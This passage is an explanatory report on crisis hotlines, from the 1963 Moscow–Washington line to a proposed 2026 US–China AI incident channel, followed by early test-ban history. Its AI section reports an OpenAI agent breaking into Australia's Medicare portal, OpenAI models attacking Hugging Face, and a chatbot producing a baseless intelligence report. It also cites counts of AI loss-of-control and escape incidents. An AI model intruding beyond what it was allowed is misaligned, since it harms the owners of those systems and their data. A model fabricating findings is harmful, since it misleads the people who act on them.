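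The hotline worked best on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. The United States was sending aircraft to the scene, and Soviet commanders could have mistaken them for an American attack on Egypt. Johnson told Kosygin what had happened and why the aircraft were there. Kosygin passed this on to the Egyptians and told Johnson he had done so. Thompson said the message made a big impression in Moscow.

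By 10 June Israeli troops were advancing into Syria, and Kosygin's tone changed. He warned that unless Israel stopped within the next few hours, the superpowers might clash, with "grave catastrophe" as the result, and that the Soviet Union would take necessary actions, "including military". Thompson checked the Russian text to make sure the word "military" was there.

Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record* describes the White House meeting that followed. Richard Helms, the head of the CIA, said he had never heard such low voices at a meeting of that kind. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, suggested turning the US Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean, and Johnson agreed. Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines were following the fleet and would report the turn to Moscow at once. Johnson replied calmly in writing, without a counter-threat, that Israel had accepted a ceasefire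 and was about to stop fighting.

Kosygin didn't believe this at first, and the two men exchanged six messages in little more than three hours. The log in the Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* shows how much faster communication had become since the Cuban missile crisis. Kosygin's threat left Moscow at 8:48 a.m. Washington time, Johnson had a translation by 9:05, and his reply went out at 9:39. Most of the time now went on translating, discussing and drafting.

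The tension eased when it became clear that the fighting in Syria was ending. Miller notes that Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. The hotline was therefore not the only reason for this, and it had also made it easy for Kosygin to deliver an ultimatum. But Kosygin gave Johnson only a few hours to respond, and if messages had travelled as slowly as they did in 1962, the reply might have arrived too late.

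According to the official history reproduced by Atomic Archive, the United States used the line in 1967 to prevent misunderstanding of its fleet movements. This fits the *Liberty* message, but on 10 June Johnson moved the fleet as a warning, which let him write politely without appearing to back down.

### Pressure and reproaches

Later leaders used the line for more than avoiding misunderstandings. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, helped draft a hotline message to Moscow. As Miller notes, Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the message was meant "to keep up the pressure".

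Smithsonian Magazine says that President Jimmy Carter used the hotline once, but *Emotion norm violations in small communities* (Simon and Simon, 2024) identifies six exchanges with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, none about a crisis that could have led to nuclear war between the superpowers. The first, in March 1977, concerned arms control talks, and Soviet officials privately asked Carter not to use the line that way again. In September 1979, he used it to complain about a Soviet brigade that had been in Cuba since 1962.

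On 29 December 1979, after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, Carter used the hotline to send what he called the sharpest message of his presidency. He described the invasion as "a clear threat to peace" and demanded a prompt withdrawal. Brezhnev answered the same day and conceded nothing. Carter then criticised the reply on television, although the hotline was meant to be private.

A year later Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted to use the hotline to warn Moscow against invading Poland. He argued that they had already used it outside a crisis. This shows how an informal rule can weaken. If leaders use an emergency line for ordinary complaints, its messages no longer signal an emergency. Kosygin had been less strict in 1967, when he turned down Johnson's suggestion of yearly summits and said Johnson could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk.

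### The 1971 accidents agreement

The two governments had partly filled the gap in the memorandum on 30 September 1971, when they signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to notify the other at once in two situations, and in advance in a third:

- An accident, an unauthorised act or another unexplained incident might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war.
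- Its warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference, and this could create a risk of war.
- It plans to launch a missile beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

A government whose weapon was involved in an incident also had to try to make it harmless. Both governments would mainly use the hotline for urgent notices.

Agreeing beforehand that certain events required a call was a considerable improvement on "time of emergency", because officials no longer had to decide in the middle of an incident whether a call would look weak or alarming. The notices also gave facts, such as the time and direction of a missile test, which the other side could often check for itself.

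The agreement still relied on each government to judge when an incident was serious enough to report. In 1980 an American missile exploded in its silo in Arkansas, and experts later disagreed over whether Washington should have told Moscow. In September 1983 Soviet satellites gave a false warning of incoming American missiles, but according to Taylor and Bean, the Soviet military didn't use the hotline to check. A government that suspects an attack may not want to ask, because the question could expose a fault in its warning system and it has little reason to trust the answer.

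### What a well-managed crisis requires

Crisis management means handling a confrontation so that each side protects its interests without an unwanted war. Alexander George, a political scientist who worked at RAND and then at Stanford, compared historical crises to see what this takes, most fully in *Avoiding War* (1991). He thought leaders should limit their aims and the force they use to pursue them. They should keep close control of their armed forces and slow down military moves to give the other side time to think and reply. Their actions should send the same clear signal as their words, and they should leave the opponent a way out it can accept.

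Kennedy's handling of Cuba fits this advice fairly well. He demanded the removal of the missiles but not of Cuba's government. The blockade put pressure on Khrushchev without killing anyone, and gave him several days to reconsider. The promise not to invade allowed Khrushchev to say that he had protected Cuba, and the secret promise about Turkey gave him a further concession. American officials concealed that second promise for years, so many people wrongly concluded from the crisis that Khrushchev had simply given in to firmness.

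George recognised that these aims conflict. A leader who does everything possible to avoid war may have to give up the interests at stake, while doing everything possible to protect those interests may start a war. Taking time to think is also risky. While Kennedy waited for answers, Soviet crews kept preparing the missiles in Cuba. George's principles also depend on both governments wanting to avoid war, so they offer little help against an opponent that has already decided to fight.

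A hotline can help leaders signal clearly, but it can't make their aims more modest. It saves hours of waiting, but a leader who can reply in minutes may feel obliged to. On 10 June 1967 a Soviet intelligence officer arranged lunch with an American official to find out how Washington would react if Soviet forces intervened. Kosygin and Johnson had dealt with the crisis before the lunch took place. If the leaders' exchange had gone badly, Kosygin would have had to act without that information.

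### How good is the evidence that hotlines help?

There is little evidence of how much the hotline helped in crises. According to the Arms Control Association, neither government has released an official list of the times they used it. Historians know most about the 1967 war because its messages are public, but they cover only one week. It is also hard to know what would have happened without a hotline. Rivals who agree to set one up may already be getting on better, and so might avoid war anyway.

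The evidence for some of the hotline's best-known successes is thin. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ credits a hotline message from Moscow in 1984 with preventing a misunderstanding over a stray Soviet missile heading towards Hamburg. The line was meant for incidents like this, but few records are available, and they don't show how alarmed Washington would have been without the message.

The spread of hotlines to other countries does not prove that they work either. Egilsson argues in *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* (2006) that governments have increasingly valued them more for prestige than for usefulness in a crisis. Some governments have also failed to answer when a rival called, a particular problem between the United States and China.

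The *Liberty* message is the strongest evidence in favour of the hotline. Johnson had information that Kosygin needed quickly, and Soviet forces in the area could see whether the American aircraft behaved as he said they would. Hotlines are probably most useful when an honest government wants to explain something that looks threatening. They are much less useful for persuading a rival that doubts the sender's motives, as Carter found. Still, a hotline costs very little compared with the weapons it is meant to restrain, so it would be worth having even if it mattered only once in several decades.

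Schelling had hoped the hotline would do more, because he thought leaders would need to communicate during a nuclear war to limit and end it. They have never had to try. Desmond Ball, a specialist in nuclear command systems, concluded in 1991 that the hotline would not survive long enough to keep Moscow and Washington in touch throughout a major nuclear exchange.

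## What could an AI incident line between Washington and Beijing do?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The public text on the channel is one sentence long, so most of what it could do depends on choices that the two governments have not announced. The 1963 memorandum on the Moscow–Washington hotline, to which some people likened the AI channel, was more detailed. It came with an annex on cables, teleprinters and code tapes, and the hotline was working about ten weeks later.

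### What the two governments agreed

On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country warn the other about AI incidents affecting national security. As Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the negotiators kept American controls on chip exports out of the talks, and Beijing did not accept at once. Leaving out chips probably helped, since the Moscow hotline became possible only when Washington and Moscow stopped treating it as part of a larger disarmament package.

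The two governments announced the agreement on 26 September, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Item seven of eight in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' version, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), provides for an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and for "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The document also includes a separate promise, below the list, that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

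*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the American version, from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The wording is nearly the same, but the subject is "Super Intelligence (SI)" and the next exchange is due "by" November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use this term. The Chinese text uses "AI". The difference is harmless while Washington uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but it could cause trouble if an official argued that an ordinary chatbot's mistake was not an "SI incident".

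Neither text defines an incident, names the offices at each end or sets a deadline for a warning. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents.

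Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi was more general, saying the two countries should work together against AI's security risks and keep it under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

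It is unclear whether officials held the November round of the dialogue as a separate meeting, or whether it settled anything about the channel. Neither government seems to have announced that the channel is open. As late as 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in a Caixin column, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the dialogue next address what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

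### Earlier talks, and a ship that nearly caused a crisis

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to bring their AI experts together, and the delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a way to manage particular risks. The Chinese side saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks.

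In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", the first concrete result of these contacts. The promise was easy to make, since few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine and neither country can check what the other has built into its command system. It also doesn't limit how AI can influence what the humans believe when they decide.

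A near-accident in the spring of 2026 shows why that matters. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells a CNN report that an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces prepared to board. At the last moment a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless, and the Americans called off the operation. CNN had four sources for the story. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesperson said they knew nothing about it.

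Humans made every decision in this case, so it would have satisfied both the 2024 statement and the one Bessent described in 2026. One person's willingness to doubt the machine prevented the boarding.

CNN published the story two days before the New York talks, and Huxiu's writer suspects a connection. Neither government has confirmed one, and Trump and Xi had already agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume formal discussions on AI risk, after holding none in the two years since Geneva. Bessent spoke then of discussing a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, probably within four to eight weeks. The first session took place four months later, in September, as part of the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

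The trade talks put AI on the agenda of senior officials who already met regularly. But trade ministries don't usually investigate software failures, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks too. So far the arrangement has lasted. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead even though the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions three days earlier.

### Why this is not arms control

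Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the channel would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of AI power between them. They also have no means of enforcement or verification. She therefore classes them as confidence-building measures. They should be judged by whether they make an unintended clash less likely, not by whether they slow the race.

This also helps to explain how Trump could agree to them. Two days before the September summit, he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, he posted that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) sees a gap between this public posture and Bessent's diplomacy. The gap is smaller than it looks, because a government can promise to report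 accidents without accepting any limit on what it builds.

Lonergan thinks both governments face the same trade-off. AI may improve their intelligence, targeting and command, so neither wants to fall behind, but each also worries that AI in military decision-making could lead to miscalculation between two nuclear powers. Beijing also sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule, so Chinese officials might regard a video as a security incident when American officials see it as free speech.

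### Designs for the line

Christian Ruhl, a researcher at the philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge, proposed an AI hotline more than two years before the summit. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) he took the 1963 hotline and the 1971 accidents agreement as models. The two countries could build a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing lines.

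Two later proposals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would meet regularly. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh propose a narrow technical line between civilian agencies. The proposals complement each other, since the standing body could agree on the definitions that the line would need.

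An outline of the November agenda, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, also gives some evidence of what Beijing wants. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the Chinese state broadcaster, published it after speaking to people involved in the negotiations.

| Design | Who answers | What they report | How fast | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhl's hotline | Leaders or senior commanders | Accidents with military or civilian AI, and perhaps large training runs in advance | Within minutes in the worst case | The two sides explain the incident or contain it together |
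| Godek and Elmgren's standing dialogue | Appointed representatives, with technical, industry and cybersecurity groups | Incidents that fit a shared definition | Under procedures that the dialogue would write | Consultation and a joint review |
| Elmgren and Koh's technical channel | The State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, each with a technical agency | Failures or misuse that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response | Faster than diplomatic cables or the existing lines | Nothing compulsory, and no discussion of blame |
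| Yuyuan Tantian's outline | Not specified | Loss of control and escapes, from an agreed list | By an agreed deadline | Some consequence for failing to report |

The biggest difference is over who answers the line. In one of Ruhl's examples, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and a commander may need to tell Chinese forces immediately that its actions are unintended. In another, a third country's AI starts amassing money on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Leaders can order a military unit to hold its fire, but they would probably need experts to explain the second case.

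Elmgren and Koh would put those experts on the line from the start. The American technical agency would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests leading companies' models before release. Its Chinese counterpart would be the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator. They would exchange routine information between emergencies so that the staff knew each other and the procedures. This design seems better for most AI accidents, but it would not have covered the cargo ship, which was a military matter. Elmgren and Koh deliberately exclude the military from running the line because they expect military contacts to suffer first when relations worsen. Godek and Elmgren's body could handle both military and civilian incidents, with a separate group for each.

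Yuyuan Tantian's outline is stricter than the IAPS proposals because it calls for obligations and some way of dealing with a government that ignores them. That might suit Beijing if the two sides write the rules together. Huxiu reports that the main unresolved dispute in September was over who defines a serious threat to national security, and that Chinese negotiators did not want the United States to do so alone.

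Experts outside government can do some of the preparation. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have long run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. Brookings (2026) credits mutual interest rather than trust with keeping it going through bad periods, and values it as a place to explore problems before governments have taken positions. Shared definitions would suit such a dialogue, because experts can disagree about a draft without committing their governments. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for international security, criticises the lack of a clear public agenda from Beijing in the renewed official dialogue, which leaves Americans to propose most of the topics.

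### A test: the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

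The case is a good test of the designs, even though Australia would not be on a line between Washington and Beijing. Suppose the portal had been Chinese.

The breach would probably not have triggered an urgent message under Elmgren and Koh's definition, because its direct effects were minor and it did not need a large-scale emergency response. An agent that broke into another country's government system would be much more likely to count under a rule based on what the AI did, as in Yuyuan Tantian's outline. That kind of rule is better for this case because a government that discovers a foreign intruder in its health records most needs an explanation when it doesn't yet know that the effects will be minor.

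But a threshold based on behaviour could produce many messages. Huxiu reports that the British think tank CLTR had recorded 1,664 cases of AI acting out of control by August 2026, including 306 in July, or about ten a day. If each case required an urgent message, officials would soon stop reading the alerts. One solution is to have two thresholds. An AI system that enters another country's government or infrastructure networks without permission would require an immediate message, whatever the damage, and other cases could go into a regular summary. The summaries would also give the staff the routine practice that Elmgren and Koh want.

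The harder problem is that OpenAI ran the agent and had the records of what it did. If the company did not tell Washington either, no American official could have sent a warning in June, however good the line was.

An incident line could have been worse than silence. In the imagined case, Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American servers and ask Washington about it. American officials check with their agencies and truthfully reply that the government knows of no such operation. If Beijing then finds proof that an American company's system was responsible, it may well conclude that Washington lied, and trust the next message less. Johnson could explain the *Liberty* incident within hours in 1967 because the ship and the aircraft belonged to the US Navy, but the American government doesn't own or operate most of the country's advanced AI.

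A reporting deadline for governments is therefore of little use unless companies have an earlier one. Ruhl's proposal could rely on a 2023 executive order that required American developers to notify the government of their largest training runs, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. CAISI's testing agreements with the main American developers provide a point of contact, but testing a model before release does not ensure that the government hears promptly about what it does afterwards. In China, the Cyberspace Administration assesses models before release, and the 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

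Elmgren and Koh admit that incident reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped. They would start on the international line anyway, because mature domestic systems may take too long to develop. It is reasonable to start negotiating now, but the line would be risky to rely on if neither government could yet get prompt answers from its own companies. Even a strict reporting law would leave some delay, because a company first has to notice what its AI agent has done.

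A bilateral line would not have helped Canberra either. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a global alert system at the UN Security Council on 23 September, as a later step after small agreements and ways to verify them. At the same meeting, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, shared incident reporting. Elmgren and Koh prefer to start with the United States and China, because they lead in AI and two countries can agree more easily than a large group. But the victims of an AI accident could be anywhere, so the American and Chinese offices should at least have a duty to pass warnings on to other countries.

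### Would anyone answer?

The United States and China already have two main emergency lines, and their record is poor. The two governments set up a hotline between Beijing and Washington in 1998 and added the Defense Telephone Link, for their militaries, in 2008.

| Event | What happened on the lines |
|---|---|
| 1999: the United States bombs the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | China does not answer American calls |
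| 2001: an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | China does not answer American calls |
| 2020: Chinese commanders fear a surprise American attack | General Mark Milley reportedly reassures his Chinese counterpart by phone |
| 2022: the Speaker of the US House, Nancy Pelosi, visits Taiwan | The military link goes unused, and China cancels several sets of military talks |
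| 2023: the United States finds a Chinese balloon over its territory | The military link goes unused again |

The 1999 case is especially discouraging. Washington said the bombing was a mistake and wanted to explain it, a purpose the Moscow hotline had served well in 1967. Beijing stayed silent by choice, not because of a technical failure. It withholds contact when it is angry, while American officials tend to think contact matters most at such times.

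The military link is also slow. Elmgren and Koh note that users have to give 48 hours' notice to set up a call. An AI agent could break into a very large number of computers in that time.

Unlike a sceptic, Ruhl sees China's habit of ignoring calls as a reason to work harder on hotlines, because Washington and Moscow also had to learn to use theirs. Elmgren and Koh rely more on the channel's design. They argue that a civilian technician who exchanges messages every week needs less political courage to answer one more than a general deciding whether to take a rare call in a crisis. They also think China will have less reason to use the channel as a bargaining chip if it fears AI accidents as much as the United States does.

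Godek and Elmgren point to the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea, as proof that regular, narrow talks can last. The agreement is mixed evidence, because China cancelled these meetings, among others, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. A channel suspended for that long is little help to somebody who needs an answer in the meantime.

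China may have more reason to answer a call about an AI accident than it had in these cases. In 1999 and 2001 the damage was done before anyone called, so China lost little by waiting. If an AI agent is still spreading through Chinese networks and its American developer knows how to stop it, refusing the call would prolong the damage.

### Reasons to keep quiet, and reasons not to believe

A government that reports an AI accident may reveal that an unreleased model exists and what it can do, or expose a security failure that foreign spies could exploit. Under the logic of MAIM, the report might even make the project a target for sabotage. Companies also have reasons to stay silent, including the risk of lawsuits and lost customers. After the false report about the cargo ship, American officials could have told Beijing why their aircraft had taken off, but they would have had to admit that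 a chatbot had nearly led them to board a Chinese vessel.

A voluntary system can't force anyone to accept these drawbacks. It works best when the other side is likely to find out anyway, because a government that stays silent and gets caught looks worse than one that reported the incident. Outsiders would probably discover many breaches of foreign networks, but they may never learn of a loss of control inside a laboratory, where a warning might matter most.

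The state receiving the message would have to decide whether to believe it, since a state that had attacked on purpose could also claim an accident. The claim is more credible if it comes before the intrusion is discovered. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American AI agent is in China's power grid and that China, judging by the intrusion alone, would think accident and attack equally likely. If China finds the agent and complains, Washington will always say "accident" when it was one, and will say so 80 per cent of the time when it wasn't. The explanation therefore raises the probability of an accident only from 50 to 56 per cent. But suppose Washington would call before China had noticed anything after 60 per cent of real accidents and only 5 per cent of attacks, because an attacker rarely reveals its own operation. An early call would then raise the probability to 92 per cent.

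probability of an accident = (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 92%

A three-month delay like the one in the Medicare case would therefore leave the victim exposed and make the explanation much less valuable when it came. The sender can also include details that the receiver can check, such as the addresses the agent used and the files it opened. Elmgren and Koh's focus on technical facts is useful for this reason. Under the 1971 agreement, the receiver of a missile notice could likewise compare it with what radar showed.

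### Whose AI was it?

Elmgren and Koh would keep attacks by states off their channel and leave them to other diplomats. They also don't want the channel used to work out who was to blame for an incident. These limits should keep it from filling up with accusations. But in the first hours nobody may know whether an incident is an attack, and officials have to decide whether to call before they find out. A sensible rule would let either side ask about any incident without implying an admission or accusation.

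The hack of Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 shows how confusing the evidence can be. OpenAI's models carried out the attack. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the Security Council that his staff tried to defend themselves with closed American models but were blocked by the models' safeguards. They fought off the attack with an open Chinese model instead. An investigator who found American and Chinese AI in the same network could easily have confused the attacker with the defender.

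Open models make responsibility harder to assign, because anyone can download one and run it anywhere. If criminals in a third country use an open Chinese model to attack an American hospital, the model's developer may know less about the attack than the hospital does. Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, which suggests that Washington might hold China responsible anyway. In such a case, the line would be more useful for requesting technical help than for pressing Beijing to admit responsibility.

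### Rules for close encounters

Another Cold War model relied less on phone calls. By the early 1970s American and Soviet warships regularly shadowed and harassed one another, and some had collided. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two navies agreed to keep a safe distance, signal their intentions, not simulate attacks on each other's ships, and review incidents every year. Officers could follow these rules without waiting for instructions from Washington or Moscow.

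The National Security Commission on AI, an American advisory body, proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Ruhl cites both this proposal and Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, who has also pointed to the 1972 agreement as a model for managing the risks of rivalry with the United States. Such an agreement could, for example, require drones to keep a minimum distance from crewed ships and broadcast a signal that no human is steering them. Each side could see whether the other complied, which it can't do with software in a data centre. These rules might prevent a collision in the South China Sea, but they would do nothing about an agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal. The memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries have promised would be a natural place for them.

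## How did arms control talks reach a first treaty in 1963?

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline in eight months, and neither had to admit inspectors. The test ban treaty that followed in August 1963 took more than eight years, and the two sides argued about inspectors for much of that time. They finally agreed on a treaty that did not cover underground tests, which seemed to require inspectors.

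### Too much to agree on at once

After the Baruch Plan failed, the United States and the Soviet Union went on discussing disarmament at the UN. For years the Soviet Union demanded a complete ban on nuclear weapons, regardless of what was agreed on inspection or conventional forces. On 10 May 1955 it suddenly moved much closer to the West. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) describes how the Soviet Union accepted the Western position on the size of armies, the timing of nuclear disarmament and a single control body. The French delegate said the change looked too good to be true.

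In their proposal, the Soviets also admitted that a country could hide bombs from any inspector. The premier, Nikolai Bulganin, said, "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control." This was a serious problem for complete disarmament, because a country that secretly kept a few bombs could threaten all those that had destroyed theirs. The Soviets wanted to settle political disputes first and hoped that inspection would matter less as trust grew. The West wanted inspectors to be free to go wherever they needed to.

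In September 1955 the United States put a "reservation" on all its earlier disarmament positions, including the ones the Soviet Union had just accepted. It now preferred President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" plan, under which each country would photograph the other from the air. Germany was another obstacle, because the Soviet Union wanted to limit the armies of smaller countries to 200,000 men while NATO was planning a West German army of 500,000.

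Talks on general disarmament did no better in 1960. A committee of ten nations held 48 sessions in Geneva, according to the U.S. State Department's *Official Report of the U.S. Delegation*. Eaton (1960) wrote in *Letter From the Chairman of the U.S. Delegation* that the committee had never reached concrete negotiations and that he had spent more effort bargaining with America's allies, particularly France.

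A ban on nuclear tests was a narrower subject, and the public cared about it. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. The Soviet Union came to favour a separate test ban. According to Time's *A Test-Ban Primer*, Eisenhower would consider a ban only as part of a larger package, until he changed his mind in 1958.

### The experts meet in Geneva

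On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. Eisenhower dismissed the offer as a gimmick, but proposed that experts from both sides study how to detect tests.

The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The two governments disagreed about the meeting's purpose, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical dispute. The Soviet government thought it was a formality on the way to a treaty and sent a senior diplomat along with its scientists. The US government expected the experts to find out whether a treaty was possible.

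The experts soon agreed about detecting tests in the air and under water. An explosion in the atmosphere produces sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris, and sound from an explosion in the sea travels a long way. But a deep underground test can be detected only by the shaking of the ground, and the experts had data from just one, an American test in Nevada the previous September.

The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts around the world. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90 per cent of underground events down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts, which would identify 90 per cent of events down to five kilotons. Estimates of how many tremors would remain unexplained ranged from 20 to 100 a year. The West wanted inspectors to visit every suspicious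 site, while the Soviet Union wanted a veto over each visit.

The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower proposed formal negotiations starting on 31 October and offered to stop testing for a year from that date. All three nuclear powers rushed to carry out more tests before then. The pause that followed, usually called the moratorium, lasted almost three years without a signed agreement.

### The Surprise Attack Conference

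A second meeting of experts, with five countries from each alliance, opened in Geneva on 10 November 1958 to discuss how to prevent a surprise attack. The two sides never agreed on what the topic included.

At the 1958 conference on surprise attack, Vasily Kuznetsov, the chief Soviet delegate, argued that nothing would work without a ban on nuclear weapons, the closure of foreign bases and cuts in conventional forces. William Foster, the chief American delegate, kept to technical matters. TASS's *USSR Note on Surprise Attack Conference* (1958) includes a Moscow radio report that Foster insisted on speaking of "reducing" the danger instead of "preventing" it. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958), which prepared the American side, had expected "discussions (not negotiations)".

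The conference adjourned on 18 December, still without an agenda. Kuznetsov told reporters that the West had turned the talks into "a means of preparing a surprise attack", according to The Press' *Conference at Geneva* (1958). He meant that Western inspectors would identify targets for such an attack.

This was propaganda, but some of the Americans had privately begun to share the worry. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had been at the conference, told Eisenhower in January 1959 that inspection would show the Soviet Union where American forces were, how ready they were and how well protected. If the system failed to give warning, the Soviet Union would have gained a great deal. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records that Kistiakowsky now thought inspection made sense only with limits on weapons. Kuznetsov had also said that inspection and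 disarmament belonged together, although the Soviet delegation refused to discuss long-range missiles.

Schelling illustrated the danger of inspections with a case in which hurricane winds had immobilised a very large share of America's main bombers. A rival that knew only that such things happened occasionally could do little with the knowledge, but one with inspectors at the bases would know exactly when to attack.

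### A new aim for arms control

The conference settled nothing, but its subject changed how some strategists thought about disarmament. Measures against surprise attack were meant to protect each side's ability to retaliate, so they preserved the weapons that disarmers wanted to abolish. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) concluded that rivals should consider any military cooperation that made war less likely or less violent.

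Schelling and Morton Halperin, a young political scientist at Harvard, developed the idea in their book *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). The aim was to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for, so a government could reasonably negotiate for fewer weapons, different ones, or even more.

For arms control to work, rivals needed only a common interest, such as not starting a war over a false alarm. They didn't have to trust each other, and they might not need a treaty either. In his 1960 article, Schelling treated the testing moratorium as real arms control, because each government held off testing, knowing that if it resumed, the other probably would too. He thought a simple rule like "no tests" would last longer than one that allowed only bombs of certain sizes, because both sides could see at once whether somebody had broken it.

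The moratorium ended the following year, when the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, blaming French tests and the crisis over Berlin. The new Soviet series was the country's largest yet and had plainly taken a long time to prepare. Western experts estimated the force of one bomb, tested on 30 October, at 58 megatons, or 58 million tons of TNT. The American laboratories were unprepared. According to Richards and Zavales, they had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case it looked like preparation to test. An informal agreement can be quick to reach, but the United States had almost no warning that this one was about to end.

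Schelling also saw that his approach required detailed analysis to work out whether a particular limit would make war less likely, and that new technology could overturn the answer before diplomats finished negotiating. For example, the same satellite might warn one side of an attack and help the other choose targets.

### When a lower limit is more dangerous

A treaty can make war more likely by allowing too few weapons, because smaller arsenals can be less stable, as Schelling's missile calculation showed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals agree on an equal limit for missiles. If either attacks, one-fifth of the other's missiles will survive, and a government needs ten surviving missiles to deter an attack. A limit below 50 would therefore leave each side with too few to deter the other.

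- With a limit of 50 each, 50 × 1/5 = 10 missiles survive, which is just enough.
- With a limit of 20 each, 20 × 1/5 = 4 missiles survive, which is too few.

The lower limit removes 60 missiles from the world and gives both governments a reason to strike first in a crisis.

However, a limit of 50 leaves no room for cheating. Suppose each attacking missile has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, so that one-fifth of the targets survive. An attacker with hidden missiles can fire twice at some targets. The table shows how many missiles it would have to hide.

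| Limit for each side | Average number that survive | Hidden missiles that would bring this below ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | None |
| 50 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 20 | 63 |

With a limit of 100, inspectors could miss dozens of missiles without putting anyone in danger.

Protecting missiles better can serve the same purpose as having more of them. If half of a force would survive an attack, a limit of 20 missiles would leave the ten that are needed. Governments that want deep cuts would do well to first make the missiles they keep harder to destroy.

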